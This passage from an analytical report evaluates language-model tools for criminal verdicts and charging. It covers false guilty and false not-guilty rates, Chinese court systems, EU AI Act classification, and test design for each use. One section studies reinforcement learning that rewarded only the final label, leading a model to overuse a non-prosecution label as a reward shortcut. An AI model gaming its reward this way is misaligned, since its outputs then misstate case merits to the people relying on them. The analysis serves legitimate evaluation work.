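| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 84.49% | 9.99% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Debate-Feedback | 42.95% | 5.34% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 36.73% | 45.08% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Debate-Feedback | 7.69% | 70.72% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OBJECTION | 46.39% | 19.05% | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt only | 90.19% | 1.16% | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Debate-Feedback | 37.01% | 50.74% | 0.12 |
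| Gemma-2-9B, OBJECTION | 29.89% | 36.10% | 0.34 |

With OBJECTION, Qwen's false guilty rate fell by 68 percentage points and its false not-guilty rate rose by 21. Separation rose from 0.06 to 0.52, so OBJECTION did much more than acquit at random. But Debate-Feedback, which has no defence lawyer, reached the same separation. OBJECTION convicted 354 of the 2,121 innocent defendants and cleared 404 of the 1,291 guilty ones, while Debate-Feedback convicted 911 and cleared 69. OBJECTION is therefore preferable if convicting an innocent person is considered much worse than clearing a guilty one. It was also faster, taking 6.8 seconds per case on the rewritten CAIL2018 set, compared with 16.1 for Debate-Feedback.

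The Llama result is better evidence for the method, because a method that only pushed models towards acquittal could not have produced it. Without OBJECTION, Llama acquitted many defendants, both guilty and innocent. With OBJECTION, it convicted more of the innocent but acquitted far fewer of the guilty, so its separation of the two groups almost doubled.

### Whether the lawyer deserves the credit

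OBJECTION combines several changes. Jeong and Lee removed them one at a time to see which mattered, using Qwen and only the two larger collections of rewritten cases. The table gives the separations calculated from their error rates.

| Version | Rewritten CAIL2018 cases | Rewritten ELAM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No lawyer | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary critic in place of the lawyer | 0.39 | 0.42 |
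| No list of elements | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| No three stages | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Jeong and Lee describe the trends on the two collections as similar, but the lawyer raised separation on CAIL2018 and slightly lowered it on ELAM. The gain on CAIL2018 is too large to be chance, but the drop on ELAM could be, since each group has only 250 people. On ELAM the lawyer mainly exchanged one error for the other, cutting the false guilty rate from 38.80% to 23.20% but raising the false not-guilty rate from 2.00% to 21.60%. Jeong and Lee acknowledge this effect, writing that the lawyer moves the decision boundary, "making verdicts fairer rather than sharper".

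Removing the lawyer from the full system should leave the prompt that combines the elements with the three questions, but the two versions performed differently on CAIL2018. The prompt had error rates of 53.21% and 3.93%, while the system without the lawyer had 27.86% and 37.14%. Jeong and Lee do not explain the difference. The lawyer looks useful on both collections when the full system is compared with the prompt, so the estimate of its contribution depends on which version is the right comparison.

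The benefit of the three stages is clearer, because without them the system could not tell guilty defendants from innocent ones at all. This fits the idea that a model does better when it has to answer one legal question at a time. Adding the lawyer to the model that Jeong and Lee had fine-tuned on rewritten cases led it to clear 98.93% of the guilty defendants on CAIL2018 and 99.60% on ELAM.

Jeong and Lee also examined the 404 cases in Natural Innocent where OBJECTION acquitted a guilty defendant. In 370 of them the acquittal came at the first stage, and in about 68% of those the model's answer contradicted its own reasoning that every element was satisfied. So roughly 250 of the 404 wrongful acquittals came from this contradiction rather than from doubt about the case. The same fault may have acquitted some innocent defendants by accident. Checking the reasoning in the correct acquittals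 would show how many, but Jeong and Lee report this check only for the wrongful ones.

Another sign that the system often acquits for the wrong reason is its F1 on Natural Innocent for naming both the right outcome and the right ground of acquittal. It was 0.47, up from 0.21 with the prompt alone but still low. Police investigators who read the system's defence arguments in 50 cases rated them 4.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.87 for the debate. That is a good result for drafting, but an argument can be persuasive even when the defendant is guilty.

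The results on the two commercial models were much weaker. On Natural Innocent, OBJECTION lowered the false guilty rate of GPT-4.1 mini only from 59.71% to 58.46%, while the debate lowered it to 54.92%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 76.75% to 61.95%. Both models improved more on the rewritten CAIL2018 cases, where the rate for GPT-4.1 mini fell from 40.36% to 21.43%. The separations of these two models are unknown without their false not-guilty rates, and the large gain for Qwen may not carry over to other models.

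The results also depend heavily on the wording of the lawyer's instructions. Qwen's false guilty rate on Natural Innocent was 58.84% with a gentler lawyer, instead of 16.69%. Jeong and Lee present this as a useful way to trade one error against the other. But editing the prompt can therefore change how many innocent people the system convicts, so each version needs its own test on both groups.

### Rewarding only the correct label

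Lu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the prosecutors' decisions, in which a model writes several answers to each case, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 2,000 cases that do not overlap with their benchmark. An answer in the right format scored 1.0 if it named the prosecutors' decision and 0.1 if it did not. An answer the program could not read scored 0. The model's reasoning did not affect the score.

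One training set contained the four decisions in equal numbers. The others raised the share of one kind of non-prosecution to 40% or 55%, to see whether more examples would help the model recognise it. The table compares the untrained model's results with those at 55%.

| Decision with the larger share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.64 → 0.08 | 0.24 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.14 |
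| Discretionary non-prosecution | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.95 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Statutory non-prosecution | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.33 → 0.16 |

After training, the model found 91% of the cases that prosecutors had dropped for insufficient evidence, up from 24%. But it applied the insufficient-evidence label wrongly eleven or twelve times for every correct use.

The reward explains why. When 55% of the training cases have insufficient evidence, a model that gives that answer every time, without reading anything, earns on average

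0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.595

The average reward in training rose to about 0.65 to 0.70, not much more than a constant answer would earn. On the balanced set, the same constant answer would earn only 0.325, so increasing a label's share increases the reward for overusing it. A right answer earns the full 1.0 whether it was based on the fact that the only direct evidence came from one unreliable witness or was just the label that usually earns the reward. The training therefore creates a new shortcut that favours dropping the case.

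The model did not give the same answer in every case. It was still right in 67% of all benchmark cases, so it wrongly applied the label to at most a third of them. It must have used something in the files to decide where to apply it. This may have been the procedural history. Every decision of insufficient evidence follows a further investigation, and presumably many prosecutions do too, so relying on that history would produce high recall and low precision. With the larger share of discretionary non-prosecutions, accuracy fell much further, from 86% to 37%.

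Lu and colleagues explain the poor result for statutory non-prosecution differently. They argue that the untrained model hardly ever gave this answer, so training had almost nothing to reward. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since the untrained model found 27% of these cases, a larger share than for either of the other two kinds.

Balanced training did less damage, but the average F1 over all four decisions stayed at about 0.46. F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.45 for insufficient evidence and from 0.22 to 0.29 for discretionary non-prosecution, but fell from 0.33 to 0.20 for statutory non-prosecution, the decision closest to a finding of innocence.

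Reinforcement learning can help. LegalOne-R1-8B, a legal model trained with reinforcement learning as well as further training on legal text and worked examples, scored higher than Qwen3-8B on all three kinds of non-prosecution. Its F1 for the statutory kind was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for Qwen3-8B. But it was less reliable at recommending prosecution, and its overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 86%, so part of the difference is a general shift away from prosecuting.

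Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer, but somebody would have to judge the reasoning, which takes a lot of work. It would be easier to use pairs of cases that differ in one element and reward the model only when it gets both right, so that giving the same answer to both would get no reward. The pairs would need to include files with missing facts as well as files with facts in the defendant's favour. Otherwise the model could learn to uphold every accusation unless the file contains a fact in the defendant's favour, as the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B apparently did in the earlier editing experiments.

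### Longer reasoning and better prompts

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still let it reason for longer or improve its prompt. Lu and colleagues tried both on their balanced set of 100 cases. The table gives the macro-F1 over the four decisions. The first three columns of scores vary the amount of reasoning, and the last three vary the prompt by adding either legal definitions of the decisions or a worked example.

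| Model | Least reasoning | Best setting | Most reasoning | Plain prompt | With definitions | With example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

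Some extra reasoning helped every model, but only DeepSeek did best at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4's collapse at its highest setting may have little to do with its legal reasoning. Even on the simpler choice between prosecuting and not prosecuting, it was right only 48% of the time, while always answering "do not prosecute" would have scored 75%. Answers that were cut off or in the wrong format would explain this better than bad reasoning, though Lu and colleagues do not give a cause.

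The gains from reasoning were largest for statutory non-prosecution, which depends on legal conditions. Qwen3.6-Max's F1 for that decision rose from 0.58 without reasoning to 0.81 with a moderate amount. Discretionary non-prosecution, which depends on how much weight prosecutors give to factors such as surrender and compensation, improved less consistently, and GPT-5.4 got worse at it. This is some evidence that reasoning helps a model apply legal conditions, but F1 can also rise because a model starts using a label it rarely used before. Separate error rates for each decision would show which happened.

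Adding definitions or an example to the prompt had equally uneven effects. Definitions raised Claude's score by eight points and lowered DeepSeek's by seven. The example helped four of the five models, mostly with discretionary non-prosecution, and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score. With only 100 cases, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. A developer who uses these cases to pick the best setting should measure the final error rates on different ones, because the best score will be partly due to luck.

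## Deciding what a court may use the system for

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what people do with the output. A system that clears three guilty people in ten would be useless as a judge, but it might still help someone choose which files to reread. Chinese courts and prosecutors already use software for several purposes, and officials and newspapers have sometimes claimed it can do more than anyone has measured.

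### Tools in use in China

The best documented system is Shanghai's "206", named after 6 February 2017, the day a Communist Party commission assigned the city to build it. China Daily reports that more than 400 people from the courts, prosecutors' offices and police worked on it with over 300 staff from the technology company iFlytek. By April 2019 it had helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). The University of Oxford's *China*, a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes a fourth version of 206 and similar iFlytek systems in several other provinces.

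The system checks that a file contains each required piece of evidence and recommends applicable laws and sentences. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that it also retrieves similar cases, suggests whether to detain a suspect, and predicts the sentence from more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Recommending the applicable law comes close to suggesting a charge, because the articles of the Criminal Law define the offences.

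Prosecutors in Anhui province launched a system in April 2025 that recommends statutes and looks for inconsistencies in case files. According to official reports, it has been used in thousands of criminal cases. Other tools check judgments after a judge has written them. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecutors' offices tried one that searches criminal judgments for errors they could challenge. The high court in Jiangsu has a platform that predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. Presumably it also issues a warning when the judge has a good reason to depart from the usual sentence.

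The published results for these tools mostly concern speed and volume. For example, China Daily (2025) reports that an AI-assisted trial system in Shenzhen cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Claims about justice come without figures. For example, Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant* reports that Guo Weiqing, president of the Shanghai court that tried out the 206 system in a murder case, said it could help ensure that innocent people do not face criminal investigation.

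A check for missing documents would not protect everybody. In the Gansu murder case, Zhao's file presumably contained both the confession and a report on the bloodstains, so the file would have passed the check even though the contents of those documents cast doubt on Zhao's guilt. The head of the Shanghai Law Society told Xinhua that the 206 system can also find flaws in the logic of the evidence, but gave no figure for how often it does.

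In late 2021, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* reported that the Pudong district prosecutors' office in Shanghai had built and tested a program for eight common offences, including fraud, gambling and dangerous driving. Its researchers said the program could file a charge from a verbal description of the case with more than 97% accuracy. The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'* (2021) carried the same account. By February 2022, Science and Technology Daily (2022) was describing the 97% figure as accuracy in judging "whether a person is guilty".

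Naming the right offence is different from recognising that someone is innocent. If every test case involved somebody whom prosecutors had charged, a program that could never recognise innocence might still name the offence with 97% accuracy. The press accounts of the Pudong program describe a test, which is not evidence of routine use, and the Oxford survey does not list the program.

No published test of the 206 system, the Pudong program or the other tools appears to cover innocent defendants or the separate elements of an offence. The tools may perform well on both, but a court that buys one cannot tell whether it does.

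### The rules in China and the European Union

The main Chinese rules are the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (2022). Under point 5, AI may not replace the judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Its results serve only as a reference, and responsibility stays with the person who decides. Users may refuse AI help or stop using it at any time. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

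Within those limits, the *Opinions* encourage a wide range of tools, including those that review evidence, recommend laws, draft documents and warn of unusual judgments. The warnings weaken a judge's right to refuse help, because a judge who closes a program that suggests a sentence still cannot stop the court's managers from running one that compares the finished judgment with a prediction.

Point 6 requires that the responsible bodies be able to examine, test and verify a system, and that its functions, performance and limits be explained in plain terms when it comes into use. It does not set a maximum error rate, require a test on innocent defendants, or expressly give the defence a right to inspect the system. The *Opinions* are addressed to courts, so they do not directly govern a charging tool in a prosecutor's office. According to the University of Oxford, China had no national legislation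 specifically on AI in criminal proceedings as of August 2025.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. *Annex III* classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. *Recital 61* justifies this by the risk of bias, error and opacity where freedom and a fair trial are at stake.

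A charge classifier that helps a judge is almost certainly high-risk under the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests how the law applies to them cannot be exempt. A program that drafts judgments is also high-risk. A program that sorts incoming claims into broad types, such as contract or inheritance, can be exempt. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address can also be exempt, provided it does not suggest what to conclude from them.

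A prosecutor's charging tool is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat public prosecutors as law enforcement authorities, and criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities. The law enforcement list includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not systems that apply the law to facts. A tool that takes the facts as given and suggests a charge might therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but fall outside both lists when a prosecutor does. The answer may depend on whether the country's prosecutors are part of its judicial system, because the draft also treats bodies within that system as judicial authorities.

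None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By that update, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management. According to the Commission's draft, classing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful under other rules. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals are not binding.

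### Whether an accurate prediction is enough

Defenders of prediction can point out that many users need only a forecast. Watson and colleagues say prediction could help litigants, lawyers and policymakers assess the likely outcome before a case begins. A defence lawyer whose client has been offered a lighter sentence for pleading guilty, for example, needs to know what the local court will probably do, including any mistakes it tends to make. If that court usually ignores self-defence, an accurate forecast should reflect this, and a program that applied Article 20 correctly would be less useful. For this purpose, the program need not check the elements, as long as it is accurate on information the lawyer has before the trial.

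A judge cannot use the forecast in the same way. The judge has to decide whether this defendant acted in self-defence, and the fact that courts usually reject the argument is not a reason to reject it here. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, argues that in law the explanation matters more than the decision. He discusses a program that predicted human rights judgments with 79% accuracy and produced lists of influential words as its explanation. One list included "court", "applicant", "January" and "February". No lawyer could base an appeal on such an explanation, because it does not identify any finding that might be wrong.

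He also argues that percentages do not suit judges' decisions. A judge has the authority to settle what the law is, so there is no independent fact for the decision to match. Its success depends on whether other lawyers accept it and whether it survives appeal. This argument works for disputed points of law, but less well for guilt. The court that wrongly convicted Che of murder in 2004 had full authority, but that did not make Che guilty. It therefore makes sense to ask how often a system calls innocent people guilty, as long as the answer does not assume that past courts were right.

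A program that perfectly reproduced past decisions would also reproduce their errors, which can be common. Bench-Capon cites error rates of more than 20% for decisions on a Dutch welfare benefit and 50% for decisions on a British disability allowance. Watson and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Pasquale and Cashwell, say that a model trained on judgments may learn how courts justify their decisions afterwards rather than what led to them.

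Bench-Capon wrote before language models could produce fluent legal reasons, so the complaint about word lists no longer applies to every system. But a written reason helps only if the answer follows from it, and in the wrongful acquittals that Jeong and Lee checked, the answer often did not follow from the reason given.

The two positions are compatible if the system's purpose is stated. Bench-Capon accepts a lower standard for limited tasks, such as a first search through a large set of documents. The positions conflict when someone uses a system's score on forecasting decisions as evidence that it can help to make them.

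### Whether a human judge makes the tool safe

The Chinese rules rely on the judge to correct the tool's mistakes. There is a good case for this, because a judge can question witnesses, notice what the file leaves out and give reasons that a higher court can review. If the judge treats the output as one opinion among several, even a fairly inaccurate tool might help by drawing attention to a point everyone had missed.

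The evidence from Shanghai is less reassuring. Wu and Lin found in data from the city's prosecutors that cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. In fieldwork, Wu and Lin also observed what psychologists call anchoring. Prosecutors who saw the system's figure first had great difficulty departing from it, even when a different sentence was appropriate.

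The higher acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were better. It could also mean that the system predicts judges' habits, that prosecutors used it on easier cases, or that judges consulted the same system and saw the same number. In the last situation, agreement between prosecutor and judge would not be an independent check. The time saved may have come from less searching for precedents or from less careful reading of the file.

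These findings concern sentencing and do not show how often a wrong suggestion about guilt changes a decision. An experiment could measure this by having prosecutors read the same files with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, assigned at random. Some of the files would concern innocent people. Comparing the groups would show how much harm a wrong suggestion does and how much good a correct one does.

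A hypothetical judge illustrates why both matter. Without a tool, the judge convicts 10% of innocent defendants. The figure rises to 15% when a tool says "guilty" and falls to 5% when it says "not guilty". If the tool's false guilty rate is *h*, then

share of innocent people convicted = 0.15*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

The table applies this to two false guilty rates that Jeong and Lee measured for the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on South Korean cases.

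| Tool | False guilty rate | Innocent people the judge convicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% |
| Model with a simulated defence lawyer | 16.69% | 6.7% |
| Model with a prompt only | 84.49% | 13.4% |

The judge decides every case in all three rows, but the outcome is worse with the second tool than with no tool. With these invented figures, any tool that labels more than half of innocent people guilty makes the outcome worse. That threshold would change with real figures for the judge, so a court cannot calculate a tool's effect from its error rates alone.

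The judge's review may also come too late to protect the defendant. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now involve a guilty plea in return for leniency, and Wu and Lin report that prosecutors may show defendants the system's predicted sentence during the negotiation. An innocent defendant who sees a prediction of three to five years might accept the offer, and the judge would then receive a file containing an admission. Defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge it and often do not know that prosecutors are using it.

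Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before consulting the system and that the defence get access to the same tools. A court could also have judges record their initial opinion, since otherwise it cannot tell whether they are correcting the system or following it. The court could then count how often judges change their minds after consulting the system, in which direction, and how often a higher court later disagrees.

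### Choosing tests for each use

The same system can be suitable for one purpose and unsuitable for another, so the tests should follow from the use.

| Use | What to test it on | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting similar charges after guilt is settled | Decisive-fact edits in both directions, with giveaway wording removed | Share of pairs in which both charges are right |
| Advising prosecutors whether to charge | Files from before the decision, including dropped cases and files with missing facts | Errors for each ground of non-prosecution |
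| Flagging doubtful cases | Innocent and guilty people, with an estimate of how common innocence is | Innocent people missed, and files reviewed for each one found |
| Proposing a verdict | All of the above, plus changes to irrelevant details | Both error rates, with and without a judge, and whether the reasons support the answer |

#### Sorting similar charges

An and colleagues have this use in mind when they describe charge prediction as a way to help judges, lawyers and prosecutors distinguish similar offences, though they call for great caution even here. Training only on convictions is less of a problem for this use, because the user wants to know how likely each charge is given a conviction. The classifier must still respond to the fact that separates the charges. BERT usually kept the old charge when the defendant carried a baton, so it would not be good enough to separate forcible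 seizure from robbery.

Guilt is also settled less often than it seems. Prosecutors cleared the village officer who had falsified records, because the offence that applied had a higher threshold than corruption. A tool that had to choose between the two offences would have treated the officer as guilty. The tool therefore needs "neither" as a possible answer unless a court has already decided the case. Organising an archive of final judgments is the safest version of this use, because a wrong label there can't lead to a conviction.

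#### Advising prosecutors

A system's suggestion to charge someone should be tested strictly, even though it comes early in the process. Chinese courts acquit so few defendants that a trial is unlikely to correct a wrongful indictment.

The test cases should include people whom prosecutors cleared, with results reported separately for each ground, because a tool that recognises weak evidence may still miss self-defence. Prosecutors' past decisions are convenient labels, but a tool that matches them perfectly only predicts what the office would have done anyway. Independent lawyers should therefore review a sample of the decisions, including some indictments, and the report should show how the tool performs on cases where the lawyers disagree with the prosecutors.

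#### Flagging doubtful cases

Here the tool only picks out files for a lawyer to read again. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases, 500 of which concern innocent people. That 5% share is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. The office uses the model with the simulated defence lawyer and flags each case that gets a "not guilty" answer. On the South Korean cases, this model had a false guilty rate of 16.69% and a false not-guilty rate of 31.29%.

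| | Innocent | Guilty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as "not guilty" | 417 | 2,973 | 3,390 |
| Not flagged | 83 | 6,527 | 6,610 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The system misses 83 innocent people and flags 3,390 files, of which 417 (about 12%) belong to innocent people. A lawyer has to read about eight flagged files to find one innocent person. If the lawyer chose 3,390 files at random instead, only about 170 would belong to innocent people.

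The result depends heavily on the assumed share. If π is the share of innocent people, *a* the false guilty rate and *b* the false not-guilty rate, then

share of flags that are right = π(1 − *a*) / (π(1 − *a*) + (1 − π)*b*)

| Share of innocent people | Missed | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 3,181 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 83 | 3,390 | 12.3% |
| 20% | 334 | 4,169 | 40.0% |

The office could estimate its own share by having lawyers thoroughly review a random sample of files. The sample should include files the system did not flag, because otherwise the office won't learn how many innocent people the system misses.

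The choice of system also depends on how many files an office's lawyers can read. Debate-Feedback, the rival method without a defence lawyer, had a false guilty rate of 42.95% and a false not-guilty rate of 5.34% on the South Korean cases. On the same 10,000 cases it would raise only 793 flags, and 36% of them would be right, but it would miss 215 innocent people instead of 83. The system with the defence lawyer would find about 130 more innocent people, but lawyers would have to read some 2,600 more files, or about 20 for each additional person found. An office with enough lawyers should probably accept the extra reading, given the harm a wrongful conviction does. An office that could read only 800 files would do better with Debate-Feedback, because it would have to leave most of the other system's flags unread.

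Flags can also do harm. When seven out of eight are wrong, lawyers may dismiss them quickly. They may also treat an unflagged file as safe, which would make things worse for the 83 people the system missed. The flag should therefore add a review and never shorten the ordinary one. It should give the reason for doubt, such as who attacked first, so that the lawyer can check that point in the evidence.

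Real results would differ from this example because the error rates come from a small model and from judgments that courts had already written, while working case files are longer and less settled. A stronger model might do much better, but the office would need to measure both error rates on its own kind of file before relying on the model.

#### Proposing a verdict

If the same system proposed verdicts, the 3,390 flags would become proposed acquittals, 2,973 of them for guilty people. It would also propose convicting 83 innocent people.

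A system that proposes verdicts needs the widest range of tests because it performs every task: establishing the facts, checking the elements, considering justifications and choosing the charge and sentence. The tests should also vary irrelevant details, including procedural ones. Hu and colleagues, for instance, varied whether the court broadcast the trial.

Current evaluations of systems that write whole judgments are narrower than this. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, in which language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer through five stages of a trial. SimCourt starts from the indictment, the evidence and details of the defendant, so it does not need a court's finished account of the facts. On 200 criminal cases, its prison terms fell within the correct statutory range 88%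 of the time. Legal experts compared its courtroom statements with those of real judges and lawyers on 30 aspects and preferred SimCourt's on many.

The scores for its judgments cover prison terms, probation and fines. For prison terms, one of the measures is the average of

|predicted term − actual term| / actual term

This measure cannot be calculated when the actual prison term is zero, so the researchers excluded those cases. They include acquittals, so a system that sentenced every acquitted defendant to ten years would get the same score as one that acquitted them all. Zhang, Li and colleagues offer SimCourt for legal training and as a reference for professionals. It may work well for mock trials, but someone would have to test it on the case files of people who turned out to be innocent before a court used it to propose verdicts.
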